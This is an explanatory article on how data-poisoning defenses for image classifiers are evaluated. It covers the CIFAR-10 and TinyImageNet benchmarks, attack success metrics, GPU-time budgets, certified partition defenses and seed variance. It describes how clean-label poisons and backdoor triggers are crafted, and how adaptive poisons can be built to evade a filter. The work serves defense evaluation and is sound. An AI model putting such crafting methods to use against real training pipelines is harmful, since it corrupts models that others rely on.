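# Evaluating poisoning defenses on small image benchmarks: computational cost, repeated runs and random seeds

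## What a poisoning evaluation on a small image benchmark measures

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. Image classifiers are vulnerable because they learn from collections too large for anyone to inspect. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites as examples Open Images, with about 9 million samples scraped from the web, and Amazon Products, with about 233 million. A poisoning defense is a method for getting a trustworthy model from such data, for instance by filtering out suspicious images or repairing the trained model.

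A few defenses, called certified defenses, come with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. The evidence for the rest is experimental. An evaluator poisons a small public image dataset, trains models on it with and without the defense, and counts how often the attack succeeds.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator is testing a defense on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, frog and ship. The attack is targeted poisoning, in which the attacker tries to make the model misclassify one particular test image, the target, without altering that image. The evaluator randomly draws a target, say a photograph of an airplane, and a wrong class for it, say frog. Airplane and frog are the class pair. The evaluator also draws the training images that the attacker may alter, usually from the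 frog class.

Then comes crafting, the computation of the poisoned images. The attack algorithm makes small changes to the chosen frogs, ideally so small that a person still sees a correctly labeled frog (hence the name "clean-label" attack). One well-known algorithm, feature collision, starts from a network f that turns an image into a list of numerical features, and searches for the picture x that minimizes

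‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

Here x_t is the target airplane and x_b is the original frog. The first term pulls the features of the image x towards those of the airplane, the second keeps its pixels close to the frog's, and β sets the balance between them. A model that learns to label x as a frog will tend to label the airplane as a frog too, because their features are similar. Witches' Brew, a later attack, uses gradient matching. It alters the images so that training on them changes the network's weights in roughly the same direction as training on the mislabeled target would.

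The evaluator now trains a victim model on the poisoned dataset and runs the target through it. If the output is "frog", the attack has succeeded. The evaluator also trains a model on the same poisoned data with the defense in place and checks the target again. If the attack fails without the defense, its failure with the defense can't be credited to the defense.

Two further controls are useful, and Armory, a software toolkit for evaluating attacks and defenses, provides both. *Poisoning* (2022), its guide to poisoning tests, explains how to turn the poison off, which shows how a defense affects a model that nobody attacked. The toolkit also has a "perfect filter" that removes exactly the altered images. No real defender could build one, but it gives an upper limit against which to compare filtering defenses.

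A trial consists of one draw of a target, a class pair and the images to poison, the poisoned dataset built from that draw, and at least one victim model trained on it. Results may well differ between trials, and may differ even between two training runs on the same data, so the evaluator repeats the whole procedure with fresh draws.

### Targeted attacks, backdoors and their two success measures

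In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern called the trigger, often a small patch in a corner, to some training images. The trained model then misclassifies any image to which the attacker adds the trigger at test time. In the simplest version, the attacker also changes the labels of the altered training images to the desired class. In a clean-label version, the attacker alters only images that already belong to that class and distorts them slightly to weaken their natural features, so that the network relies on the trigger instead.

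Terminology varies between papers. In Armory, "target class" means the label the attacker wants, and "triggers" in a Witches' Brew attack means the individual test images, although that attack pastes nothing onto them.

A targeted attack either succeeds or fails on each victim model. The poison success rate is the share of victims that assign the attacker's label to the target, so estimating it requires training many victims. With 100 independent victims, the measured rate changes in steps of one percentage point. The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N) for an observed rate p over N trials, is then 5 points when half the attacks succeed.

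Backdoor evaluations produce far more measurements per model. The evaluator pastes the trigger onto thousands of test images, runs them all through one victim model, and reports the attack success rate (ASR), the share that the model assigns to the attacker's class. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defenses, uses this definition in its software. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the ASR is computed over 9,000 images if the evaluator leaves out the attacker's class, or over 1,000 if the evaluator triggers a single class, as Armory mostly does. Including images from the attacker's class would raise the ASR by nearly ten percentage points even without a backdoor, because a model with no backdoor already assigns most of them to that class.

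An ASR of 97% over 9,000 images is a precise measurement of one model, but it comes from a single run of the experiment. Every image passed through the same trained weights, and the next model trained on the same poisoned data could behave differently. A poison success rate of 97% over 100 victims is nominally less precise, but it estimates how often the attack succeeds across training runs in general.

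The ASR doesn't have a sensible equivalent when the attacker targets a single unaltered image, so for Witches' Brew, Armory reports accuracy on the target images and accuracy on all other images. Accuracy on the targets still differs from the poison success rate, because a model might mislabel a target airplane as a ship when the attacker wanted a different wrong label.

Neither success measure says what the defense costs the model in ordinary use. For that the evaluator reports clean accuracy, the accuracy on untampered test images. Wu and colleagues add robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still puts in their true class, because a defense can break the trigger's hold and still leave the image misclassified. They also report a combined score, the defense effectiveness rate:

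DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

Suppose a defense cuts the ASR from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%. Its DER is (0.90 − 0.03 + 1)/2, or 0.935. A defense that does nothing gets 0.5. A defense that cuts the ASR from 100% to zero by ruining the model, so that clean accuracy falls from 93% to the 10% expected from random guessing, gets 0.585 and so ranks above doing nothing. The separate ASR and accuracy figures are therefore safer to read than the DER.

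### Where the victim starts and when the defense acts

In the from-scratch setting, the victim starts from random weights and trains the whole model on the poisoned data. In the transfer-learning setting, the victim reuses a feature extractor pretrained on clean data and trains only a new final layer on the poisoned data. Several attacks are much easier with transfer learning because the attacker can design the poisons for features that stay fixed during training.

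The success of a poisoning attack on transfer learning depends on what the attacker knows about the victim's network. In a white-box test, the attacker has the same feature extractor that the victim will use. In a black-box test, the victim's network has an architecture the attacker has not seen. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 85% of white-box transfer trials, 8.5% of black-box transfer trials and 2.3% of from-scratch trials. Witches' Brew, an attack designed for training from scratch, averaged 26% in the from-scratch trials.

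These undefended rates limit what a defense test can show. In the from-scratch setting, a third attack, convex polytope, succeeded in 0.7% of trials. A network with 95% clean accuracy misclassifies 5% of test images. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each wrong label comes up about 0.6% of the time without any poison, which is about the same as the attack's success rate. A defense tested against convex polytope in this setting would therefore get a near-perfect result even if it had no effect.

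Wu and colleagues sort backdoor defenses by the stage at which they act. Defenses used before training remove images that look poisoned from the dataset. Defenses used during training change the training procedure to keep the backdoor from forming, often by separating suspicious images from clean ones while the model learns. Defenses used after training prune the neurons behind the backdoor or fine-tune the weights, in many cases using a small clean dataset. Some defenses act only once the model is in use and reject inputs that seem to carry a trigger. Rejecting such inputs offers little against targeted poisoning, because the target carries no trigger.

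The stage at which a defense acts also determines which models the evaluator compares. A repair after training changes an existing victim model, so the evaluator can measure the same model before and after. A filter or a new training procedure requires training a second victim, so the difference between the two victims reflects both the effect of the defense and random variation between training runs.

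### The datasets

Five datasets do most of the work. MNIST, the simplest, holds 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. Wu and colleagues give the sizes of the other four, along with the clean accuracy that a small standard network (PreAct-ResNet18) reaches after normal training:

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training / test images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
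| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday objects, animals, scenes | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 70.97% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 / 12,630 | 98.11% |
| TinyImageNet | Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 57.81% |

The CIFAR images are 32 pixels square in their original release (Wu and colleagues list CIFAR-100 at 64), and TinyImageNet's are 64.

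Evaluators use these datasets because every trial requires training at least one new model, and a laboratory with modest equipment can train a hundred models on images this small. Computation still limits the number of trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per attack on CIFAR-10, but only 25 when they trained on TinyImageNet from scratch. Evaluators also use these datasets out of habit, since readers need to compare a new defense's results with older ones.

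### A model protocol

Before 2021, attack papers mostly used their own tests. The feature collision paper ran 30 trials per experiment, mostly with airplanes as targets and frogs as the images to alter. The convex polytope paper ran 50, always with frogs and ships. Both used the same pretrained models in every trial. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt these tests with 100 randomized trials each, then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials in a setup close to the original, but in only 7% when the alterations had to stay small and 4% when the victim was a ResNet-18, a more widely used network than the original.

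Their answer was a fixed protocol. A seeded random draw picks the targets and the images to alter, the seed being the number that starts the random generator, so every attack faces the same 100 draws. Color values run from 0 to 255, and no value in a poisoned image may differ from the original by more than 8 steps, a limit that papers write as 8/255. Backdoor attacks may use any patch of 5 by 5 pixels. On CIFAR-10 the two training settings look like this:

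| | Transfer learning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's starting point | Feature extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 | Random weights |
| Training images | 2,500 (the first 250 of each class) | 50,000 |
| Poisoned images among them | 25 | 500 |
| Victim's training on the poisoned data | 40 epochs, final layer only | 200 epochs, whole network |
| Victim architectures | ResNet-18 (white-box); VGG11 and MobileNetV2 (black-box) | One each of ResNet-18, VGG11 and MobileNetV2 |
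| Trials | 100 | 100 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 corrects a flaw in the earlier "transfer" tests, which used overlapping data for pretraining and fine-tuning.

The poison budget is 1% of the training images in both settings, but the two budgets do not pose the same threat. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% and varied the dataset size, testing each attack in its original setup. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% with 5 poisons among 500 images to 26% with 500 among 50,000, while a clean-label backdoor attack's rose from 6% to 92%. Readers therefore need the dataset size as well as the percentage to interpret a poison budget. The percentage can also mislead because it isn't always a share of the same thing. In Armory's settings, the poisoned fraction refers to one class for the simplest backdoor attack and to the whole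 dataset for Witches' Brew.

The 26% for Witches' Brew from scratch is an average of 45% on ResNet-18 (the network the attacker had), 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Some white-box transfer figures also differ within the paper. For example, convex polytope has 33% in the main results and 24% in the appendix. The standard errors for the backdoor attacks are consistent with one yes-or-no result per trial, which suggests that those rates are not ASRs in BackdoorBench's sense and should not be compared directly with them.

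Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues supply the fixed draws as files on the benchmark's website. They ask anyone who wants a place on the leaderboard to publish all 100 batches of poisoned images, so that others can check a result without crafting poisons themselves. The benchmark ranks attacks and contains no defended victims, but an evaluator can take the same 100 poisoned datasets, train one set of victims with a defense and another without, and compare them draw by draw. Poisons crafted before the defense existed cannot test it against an adaptive attack, which the attacker builds with knowledge of the defense.

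### What published defense papers report

About 73% of 183 backdoor-defense papers from 2018 to 2025 ran tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Nearly all the papers came from nine leading AI and security conferences. Most used around three datasets, so the 73% did not necessarily test only on those two. Nearly 60% of the defenses act after training and about a third during it.

The papers are less consistent in what they report than in which data they use. Roughly 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported an ASR, but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. Without clean accuracy, a reader cannot rule out that a defense stops the attack by ruining the model. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. The rest showed at most that their defense stops attackers who don't know about it. Only about 5% reported how long the defense takes to run.

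## Counting the training runs and GPU time behind one result

Most of the computing time in a poisoning evaluation goes into training models, and the number of models grows by multiplication. One success rate, for one attack against one defense, costs

T × [K + R × (V + D)]

The GPU time behind one result is T × (K + R × (V + D)), where T is the number of trials, K is the time to craft one poisoned dataset, R is the number of retrainings on that dataset, V is the time to train one victim model, and D is the time the defense adds per victim. The total for a whole paper is this time multiplied by the number of attacks, defenses, settings (datasets, network architectures, poison budgets) and defense configurations tried during tuning. This total is an upper limit because some attacks and defenses can share work.

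Epochs are a convenient unit for measuring GPU time. On CIFAR-10, one epoch is one pass over 50,000 training images. The time per epoch depends on the network and the GPU. The conversions to hours below assume 15 seconds per epoch, so a 200-epoch training run takes 50 minutes. Totals not attributed to a paper are calculated from published settings.

### Victim training in two published protocols

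The from-scratch benchmark on CIFAR-10 by Schwarzschild and colleagues uses three victim architectures, with 100 trials for each and 200 epochs per training run. The paper says only that it uses "one of each model" and reports the average, but its appendix gives a separate success rate for each architecture, with standard errors that fit 100 trials apiece. For example, Witches' Brew has a success rate of 45% ± 4.97 points on ResNet-18, and √(0.45 × 0.55/100) is 0.0497. Each attack therefore took 300 training runs, or 60,000 epochs. At 15 seconds per epoch, that is 250 GPU-hours, or a little over ten days on one GPU, for one row of the results. All six attacks would take about two months.

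Transfer learning takes far less compute. Each victim trains for 40 epochs on 2,500 images, so the three victims in each of 100 trials process 30 million images in total, compared with 3 billion when training from scratch. Pretraining each feature extractor took 400 epochs on CIFAR-100, but this happens only once per architecture rather than for every trial.

The reduced from-scratch benchmark on TinyImageNet uses 25 trials and a single architecture, for a total of 5,000 epochs per attack. Each epoch covers twice as many images as on CIFAR-10, with four times as many pixels per image, so the total is equivalent to 40,000 CIFAR-10 epochs by pixel count. The full design of 100 trials and three architectures would have been equivalent to 480,000.

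Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, used a smaller protocol for most of their own experiments. They drew ten targets, crafted one poisoned dataset for each, and trained eight victims on each dataset for 40 epochs. One success rate thus took 80 trainings and 3,200 epochs, or about 13 hours at the assumed speed. That is a nineteenth of a row in the benchmark, and shorter training accounts for more of the saving than the smaller number of victims does. (Eight victims that share a target are also less informative than eight separate trials.)

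Even with the smaller protocol, Geiping and colleagues needed 25,600 epochs of victim training to compare four attacks on two networks, which gives eight success rates. On ImageNet, which has more than one million training images, they trained one victim per poisoned dataset instead of eight.

### Crafting can cost almost nothing or exceed everything else

For the simplest backdoor attacks, K is close to zero because pasting a trigger onto images takes almost no computation. Attacks that optimize the pixels take more. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' baseline runs, feature collision took up to 1,200 optimization steps, convex polytope up to 4,000 and a hidden-trigger backdoor attack up to 5,000. Because these steps process few images, they add little to the computation of training from scratch, but they add a good deal to that of transfer learning. Four thousand steps on 25 poisons process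 100,000 images, as many as a victim processes in 40 epochs on 2,500 images.

Gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, needs only one network already trained on clean data. Geiping and colleagues take 250 optimization steps, repeat the search from eight random starting points, and keep the set of poisons with the closest gradient match. If every step visits all 500 poisons, one search processes as many images as 2.5 epochs of training, and all eight together process the equivalent of 20 epochs. Each image takes more computation than in ordinary training because the attacker has to differentiate a gradient. Witches' Brew describes the optimization as "on the order of one epoch", which fits a single search better than eight. By either estimate, crafting the poisons is a small part of the total computation when eight victims then train for 40 epochs each.

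*MetaPoison*, an earlier attack on networks trained from scratch, reverses the proportions. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) wanted poisons that work on any victim at any point in its training, so they craft them against 24 surrogate networks at different stages, from untrained to 23 epochs old. In each of 60 crafting steps, the algorithm trains every surrogate two steps ahead on the poisoned data and measures how close the resulting network is to predicting the attacker's label. It then traces the effect back through both training steps to the poisons' pixels. Afterwards, each surrogate trains for one more epoch on clean data, and any that has reached the age limit restarts from random weights.

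Geiping and colleagues convert this procedure into epochs. They treat each look-ahead step as roughly equal to one epoch, since it involves the clean data as well as the poisons:

3 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 8,640

In the product 3 × 2 × 60 × 24, the 3 stands for two look-ahead steps and one clean update, the 2 for tracing the effect back through the look-ahead, the 60 for the crafting steps and the 24 for the surrogates. Bringing the surrogates to their starting ages adds 0 + 1 + … + 23 epochs. The paper gives this sum as 253 and the total as 8,893, but the correct figures are 276 and 8,916, a negligible difference.

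Crafting one poisoned dataset with MetaPoison takes nearly 9,000 epochs, almost three times the 3,200 that Geiping and colleagues use to train victims for ten datasets. Their comparison of four attacks includes MetaPoison on both networks, which requires 20 poisoned datasets and, by their formula, 178,320 epochs of crafting. Training all the victims in that comparison took a seventh as many epochs. Despite the extra computation, MetaPoison succeeded in only 42.5% of cases on average on ResNet-18, compared with 90% for gradient matching.

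Epoch counts don't convert directly into running time. Huang and colleagues report that crafting 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 on a small six-layer network takes about 6 GPU-hours, or 5 if the attacker loads pretrained surrogates. Loading them saves a sixth of the time, although pretraining makes up only 3% of the epochs in the count above. Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, leaving out the clean updates and the pretraining. They conclude that MetaPoison takes about as much computation as feature collision, for which they cite 12,000 passes. The two papers count differently even though they share several authors and describe the same algorithm, so a reader comparing how much computation attacks need should check what each count includes.

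MetaPoison becomes impractical on larger datasets. Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet with it would take over 500 GPU-days on their hardware, whereas gradient matching took them less than four GPU-hours.

### Which defenses can share a victim

Because a post-training defense repairs a finished model, the evaluator can train one victim, save it, and give a copy to each of ten defenses. With n such defenses and fixed poisons, the cost is

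T × [K + R × (V + D₁ + … + Dₙ)]

and V appears only once. Filters and training-time defenses each need their own victims, plus one undefended set for comparison, so n of them require n + 1 trainings where post-training defenses require one.

A paper's label for a defense does not always show which budget formula applies. Spectral signatures, an early method, trains a model, uses the model's features to find suspicious images, removes them and trains again. Wu and colleagues list it as a post-training defense, while Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, list it as an in-training one. The formula depends on whether the defense ends with a fresh training run, as spectral signatures does.

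Defenses can share much less computation under adaptive attacks, because the evaluator has to craft new poisons for each defense. Against a filter that discards outliers, an adaptive attacker might add a term to the crafting objective that keeps each poison's features near the center of its class. Poisons crafted to evade that filter are not an adaptive test of a defense that prunes neurons. Each new set of poisons also requires training a new victim, so ten post-training defenses that could have shared one victim now need ten, and the total compute becomes the full product in the original formula.

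The table below gives the number of training epochs needed to test ten defenses under Geiping and colleagues' protocol (ten targets, eight retrainings, 40 epochs). It assumes that a post-training defense adds 2 epochs per victim, that a training-time defense takes as many epochs as one ordinary training run, and that every test includes undefended victims trained on the same poisons.

| Ten defenses tested against | Gradient matching (K = 20) | MetaPoison (K = 8,916) |
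|---|---|---|
| Fixed poisons, post-training defenses | 5,000 | 93,960 |
| Fixed poisons, training-time defenses | 35,400 | 124,360 |
| Adaptive poisons, post-training defenses | 35,600 | 925,200 |
| Adaptive poisons, training-time defenses | 66,000 | 955,600 |

With the low-compute attack, the adaptive test multiplies the GPU time for evaluating post-training defenses by seven, mostly because it requires training more victim models. With MetaPoison, it multiplies the GPU time by ten, almost entirely because of the extra crafting. The adaptive figures are probably too low, since they assume that crafting poisons against a defense takes no more compute than crafting them without one. An attacker who wants to beat a special training procedure may have to run that procedure inside the crafting loop.

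The computation required may be one reason many papers omit tests against an adaptive attacker. Abad and colleagues found that about 67% of the defenses presented at security conferences considered an adaptive attacker, compared with about 55% at AI conferences.

### The defense's own running time and the price of tuning

The assumed 2 epochs for D is too low for some defenses. Neural Cleanse, a post-training method, searches for a possible trigger once for each class, so it runs ten searches on CIFAR-10 and 200 on TinyImageNet. For that reason, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested it only on CIFAR-10 in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*. Other defenses train auxiliary models, often from scratch, which can make D larger than V. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, three defenses (Compatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB) did not finish within ten hours in some settings.

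D can also depend on the attack. Abad and colleagues found that some defenses ran faster on clean data than on poisoned data, while others ran slower. They suggest that the slower ones keep searching when they find nothing unusual. An evaluator who times a defense only on poisoned models may therefore misjudge how long it will take for a user whose data is clean. Testing a defense on clean data adds one more setting to the product.

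Defenses with an adjustable strength require even more training. Differentially private training, for example, limits the influence of each training image by adding noise to the gradients. Geiping and colleagues tested it at several noise levels and found that pushing the poison success rate below 15% reduced accuracy by more than 20 points. Measuring such a trade-off requires training a new set of victims at each noise level, which adds 3,200 epochs per level in their protocol.

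Tuning also multiplies the number of training runs. An evaluator who tries ten configurations of a training-time defense must train ten sets of victim models before the reported test begins. Large comparisons mostly avoid this by running each defense with its default settings. Abad and colleagues did so and concede that it probably made several defenses look worse than they are. If a new defense was tuned ten times and the others were not tuned at all, part of its advantage may come from the tuning. Abad and colleagues recommend in their guidelines that evaluators give every defense in a comparison the same tuning effort.

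### The bills of three large comparisons

Abad and colleagues tested 15 defenses against five backdoor attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four network architectures and several poison rates. They count 2,798 successful experiments, which took more than 170 days of GPU time, an average of about 87 minutes each.

The average excludes runs that produced no result. On ImageNet-1K, many runs hit a time limit of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using over 300 GB of memory. A run that stops at 24 hours takes as long as 16 average successful ones. The reported experiments used about 78% of the researchers' annual computing credits, held in two accounts on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer. Preparation, errors and repetitions used the rest. For each GPU-hour behind a published number on Snellius, the researchers used roughly another 17 minutes of GPU time on work that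 the paper doesn't show. The Snellius figures exclude the MNIST experiments, which ran on a separate cluster.

Repeating all the successful experiments ten times would take more than 1,700 GPU-days, or 4.7 years on a single GPU. Abad and colleagues describe repeats for only one configuration, in which they ran each defense ten times on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the BadNets attack (a simple patch trigger) and a poison rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of them. They recommend repeated runs for every evaluation, but their own main results don't meet this standard, and their computing budget could hardly have covered the extra runs.

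Dunnett and colleagues report 122,236 experiments, more than forty times as many. Most of the difference comes from using the same attack scenarios for many defense runs. They tested 16 post-training defenses in 288 scenarios, combining eight attacks, three datasets, four architectures and three poison ratios. In each scenario they gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, and ran each case ten times. A complete grid, with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 only, would hold 132,480 runs, so they report about 92% of it.

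If each scenario stands for one poisoned model, each model is used in about 424 defense runs. The ten repetitions use different random draws of the defender's clean images, so they measure how much a defense depends on which clean images it gets, which is useful when there are only two per class. They don't measure whether the defense would work equally well on a second model trained on the same poisoned data. Training ten models per scenario would take 2,880 training runs instead of 288. The number of defense runs could stay the same if each model were tested with one draw of clean images instead of ten.

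The number of experiments is therefore a poor measure of computation. If each took one minute, 122,236 defense runs would take 85 GPU-days. If each took 87 minutes, the average in Abad and colleagues' experiments, they would take 20 GPU-years. Those experiments included ImageNet-1K and defenses that train their own models.

The BackdoorBench comparison has the largest grid of settings. Wu and colleagues paired 12 attacks with 16 defenses, which makes 192 pairs, and planned to test them at five poison ratios on four datasets and four architectures, for a total of 15,360 cells. The paper reports 11,492 evaluations, about three quarters of the grid. Even one run per cell would have exceeded that number, so the evaluations cannot include systematic repeats.

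The full grid requires 960 poisoned models, one for each combination of attack, ratio, dataset and architecture. The post-training defenses can share these models. At least three of the defenses (ABL, DBD and D-ST) act during training, and these three add 2,880 training runs. Repeating everything ten times would require 153,600 evaluations and 9,600 poisoned models trained without a defense. At half an hour per training run, those 9,600 models alone would occupy one GPU for 200 days.

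Wu and colleagues publish their poisoned datasets and trained models. Someone testing a new post-training defense can download a poisoned model and needs GPU time only for D, the smallest term in most budgets. A training-time defense still requires training new models, so the downloads save only the crafting. But every defense tested on the same downloaded model depends on the same training run, and if that run happened to produce an unusually weak backdoor, all of them will look good.

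### Certified defenses need many models but no attack

A certified defense has a proof that covers every attack within its budget, including adaptive ones. Evaluating the certificate therefore doesn't require crafting poisons, sampling targets or doing a separate run for each attack. The best-known certified defenses for neural networks on small image datasets split the training data into parts.

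Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2021) assigns each training image to one of k groups using a hash function, a fixed rule that computes the group number from the image itself. The defender trains a separate model on each group and classifies a test image by majority vote. Adding or removing one training image changes one group, and therefore at most one vote.

Suppose that 31 of 50 models label a test image "airplane", 12 label it "frog", and the rest are scattered. An attacker who controls m groups can at worst turn m airplane votes into frog votes. The count is then 31 − m to 12 + m, so "airplane" stays ahead if m is at most 9. In general, the prediction is safe against m insertions or deletions if 2m is smaller than the winner's lead. An altered image can count as one deletion and one insertion, because its new content may send it to a different group, so a guarantee against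 nine insertions or deletions may cover only four altered images.

Levine and Feizi used between 50 and 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 and up to 3,000 on MNIST. Fifty models that each train on 1,000 images process as many images per epoch as one model trained on all 50,000, so training the whole ensemble takes about as much computation as training one ordinary victim model, apart from the overhead of starting and storing many models. That one ensemble provides a certificate for each of the 10,000 test images. The results are usually summarized as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers at least m changes. By comparison, an attack trial in the from-scratch benchmark requires three ordinary training runs for a single target.

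Finite Aggregation, published by Wang, Levine and Feizi in 2022, cuts the data into k × d smaller pieces, copies each piece into d of k × d overlapping training sets, and trains one model on each set. Every set is as large as a group in the original method, so the total computation rises by a factor of d. With k = 50 and d = 16, the defender trains 800 models, which takes as much computation as 16 ordinary training runs. Run-Off Election, published in 2023, adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes and needs no extra training because it uses the same models.

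The certificates cover only small numbers of poisoned images. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine insertions. A unanimous vote of 50 models tolerates at most 24 changes, but the from-scratch benchmark lets the attacker alter 500 images. Covering 500 insertions would take at least 1,001 models, all agreeing and each trained on about 50 images. Covering 500 altered images could take twice as many. Models trained on so few images are too inaccurate to agree that often.

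A missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack would succeed. To measure how the ensemble performs against 500 poisons, the evaluator has to run attack trials and estimate the compute with the same formula, counting one whole ensemble per retraining. The certificate also covers only the exact test image that the models voted on, so it doesn't apply when a backdoor attack adds a trigger to that image.

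The proof assumes that each model depends only on the images in its group, so that an untouched group always gives the same vote. The defender therefore has to fix the seed for each model's training. A different seed or hash function would still produce different models and votes, and so a somewhat different certified accuracy. Training ten complete ensembles would show how large that variation is. For Deep Partition Aggregation, this would take about as much compute as ten ordinary trainings.

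## Why repeated runs of the same attack and defense disagree

Repeating a poisoning experiment with the same attack, defense and dataset can change the success rate by tens of percentage points. Some of the difference comes from choices made before training, such as which image the attacker targets, and some comes from training itself, because two networks trained on identical data end up with different weights.

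### Nine sources of variation

To isolate one source, the evaluator varies it and holds the others fixed.

| Source | What changes between runs | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Target image | Which test image the attacker picks | Keep the class pair, craft poisons for many targets, train several victims for each |
| Class pair | Which two classes the attacker picks | Compare many pairs, with several targets in each |
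| Images to poison | Which training images the attacker picks | Redraw them for one target and craft again |
| Crafting | Random starting points and surrogate networks | Craft several poison sets from the same images for the same target, train many victims on each |
| Initial weights | The random numbers from which the victim starts | Reseed only the initialization |
| Batch order | The order in which the victim sees the images | Reseed only the shuffling |
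| Data augmentation | The random crops and flips during training | Reseed only the augmentation |
| The defense | Its draw of clean images, or the start of its search | Run it repeatedly on copies of one saved victim |
| GPU arithmetic | The order in which the GPU adds numbers | Fix every seed and train repeatedly |

GPU arithmetic can make two victim models differ even when they are trained with identical seeds. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and rounds after every addition, so the result can depend on the order in which it combines the partial sums, and that order can change from run to run. The difference in a single training step is tiny, but each step builds on the one before, so the weights may have drifted apart after thousands of steps.

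Initial weights, batch order and augmentation often draw on the same random generator, so a new seed changes all of them at once. An evaluator who wants to separate their effects needs a generator for each. The experiments described below mostly vary them together. In the default setup for MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues switch augmentation off, so victim models trained with different seeds differ only in initial weights, batch order and any GPU nondeterminism.

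The first few rows of the table describe differences between trials, while others describe differences between victims trained on one poisoned dataset. A little algebra separates the two. Suppose the attack succeeds on target t in a share p_t of retrainings, and let p̄ be the average of these shares over all targets. The variance of a single yes-or-no result, for a random target and a random retraining, is then

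p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_t(1 − p_t) + variance of p_t

The total variance, p̄(1 − p̄), is the sum of the average of p_t(1 − p_t), which comes from retraining, and the variance of p_t, which comes from the choice of target. For an attack with an overall success rate of 50%, the total is 0.25. If the attack succeeds against each target in half of the retrainings, all of the variance comes from retraining. If it always succeeds against half of the targets and never against the others, all of the variance comes from the choice of target. If it succeeds 90% of the time against half of the targets and 10% of the time against the rest, retraining contributes 0.09 and the choice of target contributes 0.16.

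With one victim per target, all of these cases look the same. In each trial of their attack comparisons, Schwarzschild and colleagues randomly draw one of ten pretrained networks, as well as the target, the class pair and the images to poison. This gives a good estimate of the average success rate but can't show which random choices made one trial succeed and another fail.

### Why accuracy stays steady while one label flips

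Huang and colleagues trained 72 ResNet-20 victim networks with different seeds at each of three poison budgets: 0%, 0.5% and 5% of the training images. In every run, the attacker wanted the same bird image labeled "dog". Accuracy on ordinary test images converged to about 80%, and the accuracy curves for the three budgets were indistinguishable.

Huang and colleagues tracked the adversarial loss on the target bird image, which measures how far the network's highest score for any other class exceeds its score for "dog". The attack succeeds when this loss is below zero. The loss settled at around 12 in the unpoisoned models and around −6 with 5% poison, where the attack succeeded almost every time. With 0.5% poison it hovered around zero, so the bird's label depended on the seed.

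A simple model of this threshold explains much of the disagreement between runs. Suppose the final loss for one target is normally distributed across seeds, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The poison success rate for that target is then Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The value σ = 3 used below is made up for illustration.

| Average loss μ | Success rate if σ = 3 |
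|---|---|
| 12 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −6 | 98% |

All four rows have the same amount of randomness in training, but it shows up in the labels only when the average loss is near zero. The same model explains why a small change to the setup, such as a slightly weaker poison, can move the success rate by 30 points for one target and have no measurable effect on another.

Clean accuracy varies little between runs because it averages over many such thresholds. Suppose that 7,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are classified correctly in every run, 1,000 are misclassified in every run, and each of the other 2,000 independently has a 50% chance of being classified correctly in any run. Accuracy then averages 80%, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 points. Two victim models would differ on whether they classify roughly 1,000 images correctly, but their accuracies would typically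 differ by only about 0.3 points. A single target image changes accuracy by at most 0.01 points.

Stable clean accuracy is therefore not evidence that the attack result is stable. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the target's loss also fluctuated from step to step within a run, so when the loss is close to zero, stopping training slightly earlier or later could change the outcome.

### Crafting seeds and victim seeds

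MetaPoison is a good test of whether crafting adds its own randomness, because its surrogate networks start from random weights and two searches may not produce equally strong poisons. Huang and colleagues crafted six sets of 500 poisoned dog images from the same 500 originals, again targeting one bird, and changed only the seed. They then trained 300 victim networks on each set.

The six distributions of the target's loss overlapped almost perfectly, and about half of the victims in each set labeled the bird "dog". Almost all of the variation therefore came from retraining rather than crafting, and it was close to the maximum possible for a yes-or-no result. The experiment could have missed small differences, because a rate near 50% from 300 victims has a standard error of about 3 points. It also covers only one target and one attack. An attack that optimizes against a single network from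 a single starting point may well be less consistent.

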